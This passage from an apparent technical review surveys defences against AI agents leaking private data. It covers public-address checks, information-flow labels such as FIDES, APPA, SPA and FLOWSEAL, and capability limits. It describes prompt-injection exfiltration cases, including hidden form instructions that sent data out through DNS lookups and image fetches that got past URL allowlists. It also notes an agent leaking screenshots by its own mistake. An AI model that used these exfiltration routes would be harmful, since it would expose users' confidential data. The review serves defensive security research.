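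Copilot's new abilities also gave attackers more routes. Before Copilot could create files, someone reviewing it would have had no reason to examine how OneDrive processes them. Cato searched for weaknesses using AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under researchers' direction. Using agents this way probably makes such routes easier to find, both for attackers and for the companies that need to close them.

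### Why lists of trusted sites fail

The Claude Cowork leak passed through an approved address that many customers shared. OpenAI gives two more reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites support redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request that starts at a trusted site may end at an attacker's. A short list also blocks much of the web that people use, which causes frequent warnings. Most are false alarms, and users learn to click through them.

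Data can also pass through a trusted site without a redirect. In SearchLeak, Bing's servers fetched the attacker's image. Taler advises security teams to review any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by its users, since it can serve as a relay. This advice is sound but takes a lot of work to follow, because someone has to know every function of every permitted site and check again whenever a site adds a feature.

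Data can also leave before the agent or browser requests a page. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports on SalesBleed, an attack that the security company Zenity demonstrated against Salesforce's sales and customer service agents. An outsider submitted hidden instructions through a public enquiry form, and an agent read them later while handling the enquiry as usual. The agent retrieved company names and the sizes of sales deals, which then left through the Domain Name System (DNS), the system software uses to find the server for a site's name. Looking up a name can send a query to a server that the name's owner controls, even if no page loads.

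The attack evaded Trusted URLs, a Salesforce control that removes links to unapproved sites from an agent's output. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed the weakness in its link removal on 18 August.

### OpenAI's public-address check

In January 2026, OpenAI described a defence that considers the whole address instead of the site's reputation. It works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that scans the web much as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
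2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system compares that exact address with the crawler's index.
3. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it without asking the user.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user before anything opens it.

The warning says that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. It also shows the address, so the user has a chance to spot their own data in it.

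The check relies on the crawler having no access to users' conversations. If such a crawler has already found an address in public, the agent can't have created that address by adding the user's secrets to it. But if the index also collected addresses from conversations, an address containing private data might enter it and later pass the check.

The same reasoning applies to much of the redirect problem. A public address may still forward the agent to a hostile site, but the public address itself contains nothing new about the user. The check would also have caught the Rovo request, because no crawler could have found an address that Rovo had just built from a company's private tickets.

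OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address when it fetches something. The check doesn't establish that a page is truthful or free of hidden instructions. An agent might load an approved page, follow instructions on it and write private data into a calendar event, even though the check worked as intended. The guarantee also excludes leaks that the user approves after seeing the warning. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a small leak remains possible even with the check in place.

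The check can also flag harmless addresses, because many useful ones have never appeared in public, such as a link to a shared document or a page for tracking a parcel. An agent doing personal errands will probably meet these more often than one reading the news, so the user may see more warnings or the agent may have to give up on a page it needs. OpenAI's objection to frequent false alarms applies here too, though presumably less strongly than to a short list of famous sites, because the index covers far more of the web. Rehberger believes that ChatGPT treats an address the user enters in a message as safe for the rest of that chat, which would reduce the problem.

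Where a company applies the check matters as much as how it works. OpenAI introduced an earlier safeguard for addresses in December 2023 but didn't make clear how it decided which ones were safe. According to Embrace The Red, the safeguard was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps, and Rehberger found ways around it elsewhere. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. Rehberger considers the newer design a significant improvement but warns that an OpenAI developer who doesn't know about it could release a feature without it.

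### Safe Url

In March 2026, OpenAI described the defence in broader terms under the name Safe Url. The system tries to detect when information the assistant learned in a conversation is about to reach a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

OpenAI applies Safe Url when an agent opens pages or saves bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question across many sources. Covering searches is sensible because a query can contain private data, as with the agent that told a shop about the buyer's divorce.

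Saving a bookmark may send nothing to the bookmarked site, but opening it later sends the full address, and by then the user may have forgotten that an agent created it. If the address is checked when the bookmark is saved, the system can still trace where its contents came from. The same approach would suit links in generated files, which in ReLeak sent nothing until after the conversation.

Applications that an agent builds in ChatGPT run in a sandbox, which OpenAI says can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent. This protection depends on the sandbox detecting every route by which data can leave, and Microsoft's sandbox failed to do this.

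Neither of OpenAI's posts reports how many leaks the check has stopped or how often users see a warning. Like other controls on a sink, the public-address rule also works when no attacker is involved. For example, if an agent puts a customer's name into a new address by mistake, the index won't contain that address.

OpenAI's check can't help when another company's software makes the request, unless someone runs the check on the address before the agent writes it. The controls for messages, files and sandboxed code therefore differ between products.

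| Output | Who makes the request | Who sees it | Published control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page address that the agent opens | The agent's page-opening tool | The site's owner | OpenAI loads only publicly known addresses automatically; Rovo had no such check when PromptArmor published |
| Image in a Copilot answer | The user's browser, then Bing's server | Microsoft and the owner of the image's server | Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026 and the ReLeak image flaw on 15 November 2026 |
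| Link in a chat message | The messaging app, when it builds a preview | The linked site's owner | Developers can turn previews off in Slack and in OpenClaw's Telegram settings |
| Office or PDF file that Copilot saves | Microsoft's background processing | The owner of the server in the link | Microsoft patched the flaw on 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot runs | The code itself, from inside the sandbox | The owner of the server that the code contacts | Microsoft patched the flaw on 17 September 2026 |
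| Output of a Salesforce agent | Software that looks up a site's name | Whoever runs the name's DNS server | Salesforce fixed its link removal on 18 August 2026 |
| Bookmark saved in Atlas | The browser, when someone opens the bookmark | The bookmarked site's owner | OpenAI applies Safe Url to bookmarks |

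## Specifying who may read each piece of data

To prevent a leak, software has to compare the data's reader set (who may read the data) with the output's audience (who will be able to read the output).

Computer scientists have studied labels that specify who may read data since the 1970s, and their methods apply to agents with few changes. Recording who can read what an agent writes is harder, because that depends on things outside the agent, such as a calendar's sharing settings or a file store's background processes. Somebody has to find these out and keep the record current.

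### Contextual integrity

One basis for deciding who may read a piece of data is contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is judged by the norms of its context. Nissenbaum (2004) used it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public places.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five values:

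- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions on the transfer, such as confidentiality.

Judging a flow requires all five. Suppose the manager's agent sends Dana's redundancy terms to the personnel department in confidence. Nobody would object. If the agent puts the same terms in the team calendar, the sender, subject and type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes and the terms are no longer shared in confidence.

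Privacy in this sense allows people to share information when the flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy when tenants tell landlords about their finances, for example. The theory therefore suits agents, which have to pass information on to be useful. But it is hard to turn into software because norms can be unwritten or approximate, and they differ between cultures and change over time.

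A list of permitted readers is much cruder. It records who may receive the data but omits most of the other context, so it can't distinguish a payroll clerk who needs a salary figure for work from the same clerk asking out of curiosity. Its advantage is that a program can check it exactly.

Nissenbaum also identifies a gap in the theory. No norm governs raw signals such as mouse clicks, because they have no obvious meaning, yet a company can infer sensitive facts from them. The browser agents leaked information in much this way when they revealed a user's religion by opening a particular page. A reader list has the same gap unless someone thinks to label the agent's choice of page.

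### Denning's lattice

Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes a way to control where the contents may go. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and a flow rule states which classes may pass information to which others. When a program combines data from several classes, a mathematical operator determines the class of the result. The program may write the result to a destination only if the flow rule allows information to pass from the result's class to the destination's class.

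Denning derived the structure by requiring the rules to be consistent. If data may go from A to B and from B to C, the rules must also let it go straight from A to C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on the direct transfer by making two permitted ones. Denning used similar arguments to show that the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. In one of Denning's examples, data combining medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

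Sets of readers fit this structure. To combine two labels, the system takes the intersection of their reader sets. For example, if finance and personnel staff may read a budget, and personnel and legal staff may read a staffing plan, then only personnel staff may read a summary of both.

Denning's model also covers what a program reveals by doing nothing. If a program changes one value only when another is zero, anyone who sees the first value unchanged learns that the second wasn't zero. An agent could leak data in the same way. If it cancels a user's holiday only when a medical test comes back positive, a colleague who can see the calendar may learn the result, even if the agent never writes it down.

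The model leaves out covert channels, but few of the documented leaks in agents use them.

### The decentralised label model

Denning's classes work best when one organisation sets the rules for everybody. An agent often handles data from several parties who don't fully trust one another, such as a company and its customers. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, let each of the data's owners set a separate policy.

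A label in their model lists the data's owners and the readers each owner accepts. Suppose one owner accepts Readers 1 and 2, and another accepts Readers 2 and 3. Only Reader 2 may see the data, because every owner must agree. Any program may make a label stricter, but a program can loosen an owner's part of the label, which is called declassification, only if it acts with that owner's authority.

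Myers and Liskov illustrate the model with a medical study in which researchers run patient data through a statistics package that contains its supplier's private database. The result therefore starts with two owners, the researchers and the supplier, and only the supplier is on both reader lists. The supplier removes its own restriction so that the researchers can read the result, but it can't release the patient data to anyone else. A single merged reader list couldn't support this, because it wouldn't record who imposed each restriction.

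In the model, every output channel also has a label that lists its readers, and Myers and Liskov say this label must "reflect reality". If several people can pick up pages from a printer, its label has to list all of them. A program may write data to the printer only if the data's label permits every one of those readers. Myers and Liskov leave the creation of channels to trusted code that accounts for the physical devices.

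That assumption was reasonable for a printer down the corridor. But an agent's output channels include other companies' calendars and file stores, and the code connecting the agent to them may be unable to find out who can read what the agent writes.

### Labels for language models

The code of a conventional program shows which inputs affect which outputs, so software can check many of these data flows before the program runs. A language model mixes everything it has read, so it is safest to assume that any output may depend on any of it. The label specifying who may read the data must then cover the whole conversation. It gets stricter with each restricted document the model reads, which increasingly limits what the agent can do.

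*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a system called FIDES. Its labels can record who may read a piece of data and whether the data is trustworthy. When data is combined, only readers permitted for every piece may read the result. If a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them.

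CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Each tool has a policy that uses these records to determine whether a call is allowed. For example, an email tool's policy could stop the agent from attaching a document that the recipient isn't permitted to read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL uses separate model roles to control the agent and to read untrusted data. This separation gives a hostile document less chance to influence what the agent does.

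### APPA

Kravchenko and colleagues wanted labels that work with an ordinary agent, without a permanent division into separate models. Their system, APPA, is a monitor between the agent and its tools. Its label is a pair (R, t), in which R is the set of permitted readers and t is a level of trust, such as "suspicious" or "trusted". When the agent takes in something new, APPA combines the two labels:

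(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The new label keeps only the readers in both sets and takes the lower level of trust. Suppose an agent has read a trusted contract that only finance and legal staff may read. It then opens a public web page, which anyone may read but whose contents are suspicious. Finance and legal staff may still read whatever the agent writes, but the trust level drops, so the agent can no longer use tools that require trusted input. If the agent next opens a file that only finance staff may read, legal staff may no longer read what it writes.

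The label's trust level limits what an attacker's instructions can achieve, while its reader set also applies when there is no attacker and the agent has chosen the wrong audience.

APPA checks each call before the tool runs, using the label the call would produce. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A monitor that used only the label from before the call would allow it, because the agent hadn't yet read the ledger. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call if the recipient is unsuitable, before the tool reads anything. It then checks the tool's response, since an outside service may return something that isn't in its description.

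Many tools have no such description. APPA marks their results "Unknown", which is separate from the scale between suspicious and trusted. The agent can keep working with the data until it attempts a call that depends on the missing information, such as sending a message outside the company. A component the company approved in advance may then assign a label no more permissive than a fixed limit. If no such component applies, APPA blocks the call. A company can therefore start with few labels and add more where blocked calls disrupt work.

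Reading more data can never fix a blocked recipient, because labels only get stricter. APPA instead suggests ways around the block:

- An authorised person or program can approve that exact call. The approval leaves the label as it was, so it doesn't carry over to later calls.
- An approved program can remove the sensitive parts of the data.
- The agent can read risky material in a temporary branch of the conversation, so that the main conversation keeps its earlier label.

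The last of these must happen before the main conversation takes in the material. The company can limit the branch to answers in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity rating, with no free text. A hostile page might still make the branch return a false rating, and even a choice from a short list can reveal a little private information. The company must decide in advance how far to trust these answers and who may read them.

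Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 trials with the models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks based on a published list of agent security risks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios. They scored what happened, such as which messages the agent delivered, instead of asking another model to judge. In half the trials, extra prompting encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in its material.

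No attack succeeded in the 1,320 trials that APPA guarded. On AgentThreatBench, attacks on unguarded agents succeeded in 40% to 69% of trials with the extra prompting. Guarded agents completed 64% to 77% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks. The ways around a block accounted for much of these completion rates. GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35% of the Bench-Corp tasks when Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested remedies, and 56.5% without temporary branches.

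The comparison with FIDES is less convincing. Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves, with policies that didn't express some of the rules Bench-Corp tests, including those about exact recipients. In one ordinary AgentThreatBench setting, DeepSeek completed more tasks with FIDES than with APPA (72.5% against 64.2%), because the FIDES configuration didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user. The trials are also repeated runs of only 44 task designs.

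They left out AgentDojo, an older benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, partly because current frontier models resist its planted instructions without any defence. Strong results on AgentDojo are therefore weaker evidence for a defence than they once were.

APPA's guarantees assume that every tool's description is accurate. The trials couldn't show how often descriptions would be accurate in a real company, where somebody has to write one for each calendar, ticket system and file store.

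### Audience-tagged memory

Many personal agents remember facts from one conversation and use them in another. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes labelling each remembered fact with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may recall the fact only if every current viewer was among them.

Suppose Maya owns an agent that also talks to her colleagues Ben, Chloe and Tom. The table shows which facts the agent could recall in three conversations.

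| Remembered fact | Original audience | With Maya and Ben | With Maya, Ben and Chloe | With all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has applied for another job | Maya and Ben | Yes | No | No |
| The product launch is two weeks late | Maya, Ben and Chloe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maya plans to promote Chloe | Maya | No | No | No |
| The office closes at six | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When Maya talks to the agent alone, it can recall all four facts.

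An audience here is a set of people, not a channel name. If Maya, Ben and Chloe discussed the delay in a channel called "launch" and Maya then adds Tom, the agent can no longer recall the delay there, although the channel's name hasn't changed. If the original three move to an email thread, the agent can recall it there. If the data were labeled only "launch channel", the agent would wrongly be allowed to recall the delay in the first case and wrongly be blocked in the second.

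If the agent can't tell who is present, it recalls only public facts. The rule also limits what a hostile participant can do. If Tom plants a false statement in a private chat with Maya's agent, the agent can repeat it only to Maya, Tom or both. The rule protects only confidentiality, so the false statement could still mislead Maya.

Under this rule, the agent sometimes withholds facts that everyone in the conversation already knows. If Maya tells Ben about an office move and later tells Chloe separately, the agent records two facts with different audiences, and it can use neither when all three talk together. Liu accepts this limitation because the agent would have to judge the content of the two facts to recognise that they match, and a wrong judgement could cause a leak.

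The system checks who may read the data before the model receives any of it. Liu argues that filtering the model's answer is too late because the model has already read the forbidden fact. When a summary mixes facts meant for different audiences, the system can't check each fact separately, so it withholds the summary from everyone except the owner.

Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios. In every one, the model received all the facts it was allowed to see and no forbidden ones. In the 16 scenarios that tested the fallback, the system correctly released only public facts. These results confirm that the software followed the rule, but they don't measure resistance to real attackers. Liu acknowledges that the absence of leaks follows from the design. The system also depends on the messaging service to identify the participants correctly.

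The rule controls what the agent recalls, but not what it does with that data. It lets Maya's agent recall Ben's job application in a private chat with him, but doesn't stop the agent from then writing it in the team calendar. Liu leaves the safety of actions out of scope, so a complete defence would also need to check each write, as APPA does.

### Model Context Protocol tool hints

The Model Context Protocol defines four labels for tools, which it calls hints, but they give little information about who can read a tool's output. The current version, announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), mainly changed how applications connect to servers, and the announcement mentions no new tool hints. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference page for the official Python software, gives the exact definitions and default values of the four hints.

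| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the supplier omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes and not only additions | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with external entities | True |

A tool for adding calendar events would have the same four hint values whether the event went into a private calendar or one that the whole company could read. This is because the hints describe the tool and don't reflect the arguments of each call, which determine the audience.

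The open-world hint comes closest to describing observers. For example, web search is open, while a tool for the agent's own memory is closed. But the hint is only a yes or no and doesn't identify the observers. According to the Model Context Protocol, "external" can also mean outside a company's network or outside a single computer, depending on where the server runs. A company could reasonably mark its internal wiki as closed even though thousands of employees read it.

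Two other fields in the protocol are less relevant than they sound. Content can have an "audience", but the only choices are the user and the assistant. The July release added a setting that controls whether a shared cache may give one user's response to others, but it applies to lists and documents that the server supplies, not to anything the agent writes.

The hints can also be false, since suppliers write them. According to the reference page, applications should never base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

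In March, the maintainers listed five proposals for new labels, including trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI had drafted together. A working group was also due to consider labelling a tool's responses and determining some of the labels while the tool runs. Such labels could at least differ between two documents from the same tool. Suppliers can already add their own fields, but ordinary applications ignore fields they don't recognise.

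### Who writes the labels

Liu's system needs the least work because it takes each audience from the list of participants in a conversation. It therefore works only where such a list exists. A shared folder or a public repository has readers who never take part in a conversation.

Under the decentralised label model, data owners set the policy, and trusted code assigns a label to each output channel. Whoever deploys APPA must describe the tools and approve any exceptions. Someone must also write Claude Code's lists of trusted destinations, which cover where data may go but not who may read each item.

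The person writing a label may not know enough to get it right. A calendar's supplier knows how sharing works but not which colleagues should learn about a redundancy, while the manager who knows that may never have looked at the calendar's settings. APPA lets a company connect its directory of staff groups, which should help keep group membership accurate, but the directory doesn't show who has access to a particular calendar.

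### When sharing settings change

None of these schemes can hide notes that an agent has already written from people who gain access to the calendar later.

Some changes in who may read data are easier to handle before the data is written to an output channel. Myers and Liskov keep group membership in a database, so a new member of a group gains access to data labelled for that group without anyone relabelling it. But an output channel's label can't change, so if more people start using a printer, its label is wrong until someone sets up a new channel with the right readers.

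APPA can look up group membership through an approved directory, but its search for ways around a block doesn't model outside changes such as wider access to a file. Liu's rule checks the current list of participants each time the agent recalls something, so the check includes Tom once he joins a channel. The rule doesn't control whether Tom can read messages the agent posted there before he joined. Liu lists outdated labels among the cases that still need testing.

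The protocol's hints need no update when a calendar's sharing settings change, but only because they never described its readers.

### Servers and background processes as readers

Myers and Liskov define a reader broadly enough to include a server or a background process. APPA's reader identities could presumably include these too. But before anyone can list a process as a reader, such as the one that followed links in Copilot's saved files, they have to know it exists.

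Costa and colleagues come closer to this problem when they describe what an attacker might observe. They note that a web search can have effects visible to outsiders, such as a change in a site's visitor statistics, as in the Vanderbilt University case. Treating the search as public output would account for those outsiders without naming each one.

Liu's system treats people and other agents alike if they take part in a conversation. The rule doesn't cover the messaging company's preview server, because it isn't a participant. Maya's agent could correctly conclude that only Maya and Ben were present and write a link containing Ben's news. The news would still reach the linked site when the app built a preview.

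## Blocking writes by fixed rules, and what it costs

Software can block an agent's writes using fixed rules based on the agent's capabilities or the labels on its data, without relying on a model to judge whether a write looks safe. An attacker can't use persuasive text to override a fixed rule, but the rule also blocks legitimate work that it can't distinguish from a leak. The crudest rules disable a whole capability and need no labels, while the most precise ones compare labels at every tool call.

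### Taking away a capability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

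The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change of state. Creating a calendar event counts, even if the designer never thought of it as communication. Gemini had read both an outsider's invitation and the user's private meetings, so under this rule it would have needed approval to create the event that leaked those meetings.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email agent. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment without private data. Alternatively, it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, unless a person had checked the draft. An agent may also change its permissions during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the web is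 still in the agent's context.

The rule is easy to adopt because nobody has to label any data. However, it addresses only prompt injection, and Meta lists agents' own mistakes among the threats the rule doesn't cover. A coding agent that reads only trusted material can satisfy the rule and still publish its user's screenshots, as happened in PixelLeak.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that removes capabilities from ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also loses Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and may not display images in ordinary answers. These restrictions block the kinds of leak found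 in Rovo and Copilot, where data escaped in page and image addresses.

Connected apps are harder to handle. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting blocks app writes that conflict with it on personal accounts, but administrators of managed workspaces must choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to rate each write by who can see its result. A write in a trusted app is high risk if its visibility is broad or uncertain, and medium risk if the administrator is confident that only trusted people can see it. This advice is sound, but administrators must still work out for themselves who can see each write.

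Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it stops every leak. It turns off agent mode, so it suits people who handle sensitive material and can do without an agent.

Google limits the sites that the agent in its Chrome browser can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites for each session. The agent may only read from sites on the first list, but may also click and type on sites on the second. The browser can withhold everything else, including an unrelated site's frame embedded in a permitted page. Data from the permitted sites can then go only to sites on the second list. Chrome also restricts addresses that the model composes to known public ones, much as OpenAI's public-address check does.

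Drawing up these lists takes judgement, although enforcing them doesn't. A "gating function" decides which sites are relevant to the task. When the agent tries to open a new site, a variant of the model that Google uses to check actions decides whether the site is relevant. Google doesn't show this variant any web content, so a page can't influence it directly.

The first version was also simpler than the design, since it tracked only the writable sites. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 and found that Chrome still met the preconditions for one site to steal another's data through the agent if a prompt injection succeeded. They carried out the full theft only in OpenAI's Atlas.

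Even when both lists work, they miss many office leaks because they apply to whole sites. The manager's own calendar and the team calendar are usually on the same site, so an agent allowed to write to one is also allowed to write to the other.

### Two rules for every tool call

Information flow control can tell the two calendars apart, provided that their labels do. FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling an agent's data, checks each tool call before it runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

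- Trusted action: the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

If S is the data's reader set and R is the channel's audience, the permitted-flow rule requires R ⊆ S.

The trusted-action rule stops a stranger's email from causing any write. The permitted-flow rule limits where the data can go, but an attacker can still steer the agent.

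A company that applied both rules to every outgoing message would get strong protection, but the usual test configuration is weaker. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the same policies as Costa and colleagues and let a tool send data out if the call satisfies either rule. The reasoning is that when nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, a disclosure to someone outside the reader set is presumably deliberate.

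That assumption is fair for a user but doubtful for an agent. If the manager's agent has read only trusted material and writes Dana's redundancy terms in the team calendar, the system allows the call as a trusted action. To catch unprompted leaks, a system has to enforce the permitted-flow rule even when everything the agent has read is trusted.

### How labels spread

The main objection to this approach is that a model's output has to carry the labels of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, supports information flow control but lists separating sources inside a model as an unsolved problem.

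The labels then soon become unusable, and after a morning's work the agent may have no permitted place left to write. Suppose an agent opens a file that only Maya and Ben may read, then one that only Maya and Chloe may read. From then on, only Maya may read anything the agent writes, so it can't answer even an unrelated question from Ben about lunch. Reading one untrusted email similarly restricts the agent's consequential actions.

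Costa and colleagues measured how much such rules reduced task completion on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks simulate office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. They gave a GPT-4o agent labels and rules but no way to limit how far the labels spread. The table shows the percentage of tasks that this agent, the same agent without rules, and the full FIDES design each completed without an attack.

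| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and rules only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple agent lost most of its Slack tasks. It did well on travel tasks because many of the travel tools could run after it had read untrusted content, as long as no confidential data reached the wrong reader. So the objection holds for an agent that reads everything directly, and the more elaborate designs are attempts to avoid that.

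### Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

FIDES limits the spread by keeping restrictive data in variables, out of sight of the planner, the model that chooses the tools. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted text in variables.
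2. The planner has a quarantined model, which has no tools, check the emails for a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads this answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the event details into another variable.
4. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it, and FIDES checks the call before it runs.

A hostile email can't give the planner new instructions this way, but its sender can still choose the event's details, including the participants, who can see the event. A stricter policy could require trusted participants, but it would also block the task when the email is legitimate, because the names still come from the email.

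In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the agent without rules. Hiding data cut this to 21, and adding the rules cut it to zero. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the simple agent under the same rules, and 16 points more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Many of the tasks that still failed were banking tasks in which the user wanted the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule can't tell a real bill from a planted one if both arrive as untrusted text.

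The zero depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. They also hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it had fewer permitted readers, so the results don't show how well hiding data would work for Maya's two files.

FIDES controls what the agent writes but not what its choice of actions reveals. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something private, as a website did in *AgentTell* when an agent opened the help guide for one subscription plan. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible write after the agent had read anything private.

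*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does track such choices. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with six kinds of step, including conditions and loops. A checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects the whole plan if any call would break a rule. Every step inside a condition inherits the label of the data the condition depends on. For example, if a plan cancels a holiday only after a positive medical test, the cancellation carries the test result's label.

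SPA never returns a rejected plan for revision, because an unsafe plan might get through after enough attempts. This makes it stricter than FIDES, whose planner can try something else after a block.

SPA is designed for agents that keep data between requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay the invoice. The number is dangerous even if the invoice contains no instructions. SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of what the stored item is. If the new plan retrieves the invoice, it still carries its original label.

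With GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, SPA let no attack succeed in 949 AgentDojo runs. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, 0.2% of attacks were counted as successful, including two in runs where SPA had rejected the plan. However, the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the multi-request version. The checker rejected about half of the plans, typically because they passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input.

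The checks clearly reduced the number of completed tasks, but it is hard to tell from these tests whether they were worth it, because planning in advance had already held attacks to 0.4% and 0.3% without them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks barely test delayed threats like the invoice, so the checks may help more than these results show.

### Declassification

A system can also let a label tighten and loosen it afterwards. FIDES can record the type of answer the quarantined model gave, because a yes or no carries less information than free text. A policy may then release a yes-or-no answer but hold back free text.

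Restricting answers works better against hostile instructions than against leaks. One bit is too little to carry an attacker's command, but it can reveal a whole secret, such as whether Dana will lose her job. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so those results are not evidence for or against this method.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, leave the decision about release to a separate model. Their system, FLOWSEAL, is for agents that deal with outsiders who seek private data through ordinary-looking requests, with no hidden instructions. It starts from a store of sensitive records, each labelled with its owner and permitted readers, and keeps track of which ones the agent has read. Code outside the agent then intercepts every call that writes or shares something and sorts the recipient into one of three groups:

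- Trusted: the write goes ahead. At first, only the data's owner is in this group.
- Untrusted: FLOWSEAL blocks the write, whatever it contains.
- Unknown: a checking model compares the proposed text with the protected records and decides whether the text reveals anything from them.

The checking model never receives the conversation, so an outsider can't prompt it directly. The agent can also ask the owner for permission, and granting it makes the recipient trusted for the records in question.

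With FLOWSEAL, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. Against one of them, it leaked 0.5%, compared with 52.2% under a defence that relied on instructions to the model. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best instruction-based defence. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate for one attack was 34.7% under another defence and zero with FLOWSEAL.

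Fixed rules account for only part of these good results. The code guarantees that a check takes place, but a model decides what may go to unknown recipients. When Shim and colleagues made the system block all unknown recipients, it completed no harmless tasks. It leaked 24.9% of the items under one attack when they made it allow all unknown recipients. Their formal proof of confidentiality therefore makes an exception for the checker's errors, which mostly involve paraphrases.

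FLOWSEAL was also too cautious when disclosure was right. When the owner would have consented if asked, FLOWSEAL's agent shared the requested data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. This was mainly because it asked less often.

FIDES uses ordinary code to check labels. Shim and colleagues didn't test it, and they dismiss it by wrongly claiming that a language model does all its policy enforcement. FIDES might well block some of their attacks by treating the outsider's messages as untrusted.

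### Asking a person

A system can also let a person overrule the block. Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair test of fixed rules should include this option, since many agents without such rules already ask for approval before every consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule, so the benefit should be fewer interruptions.

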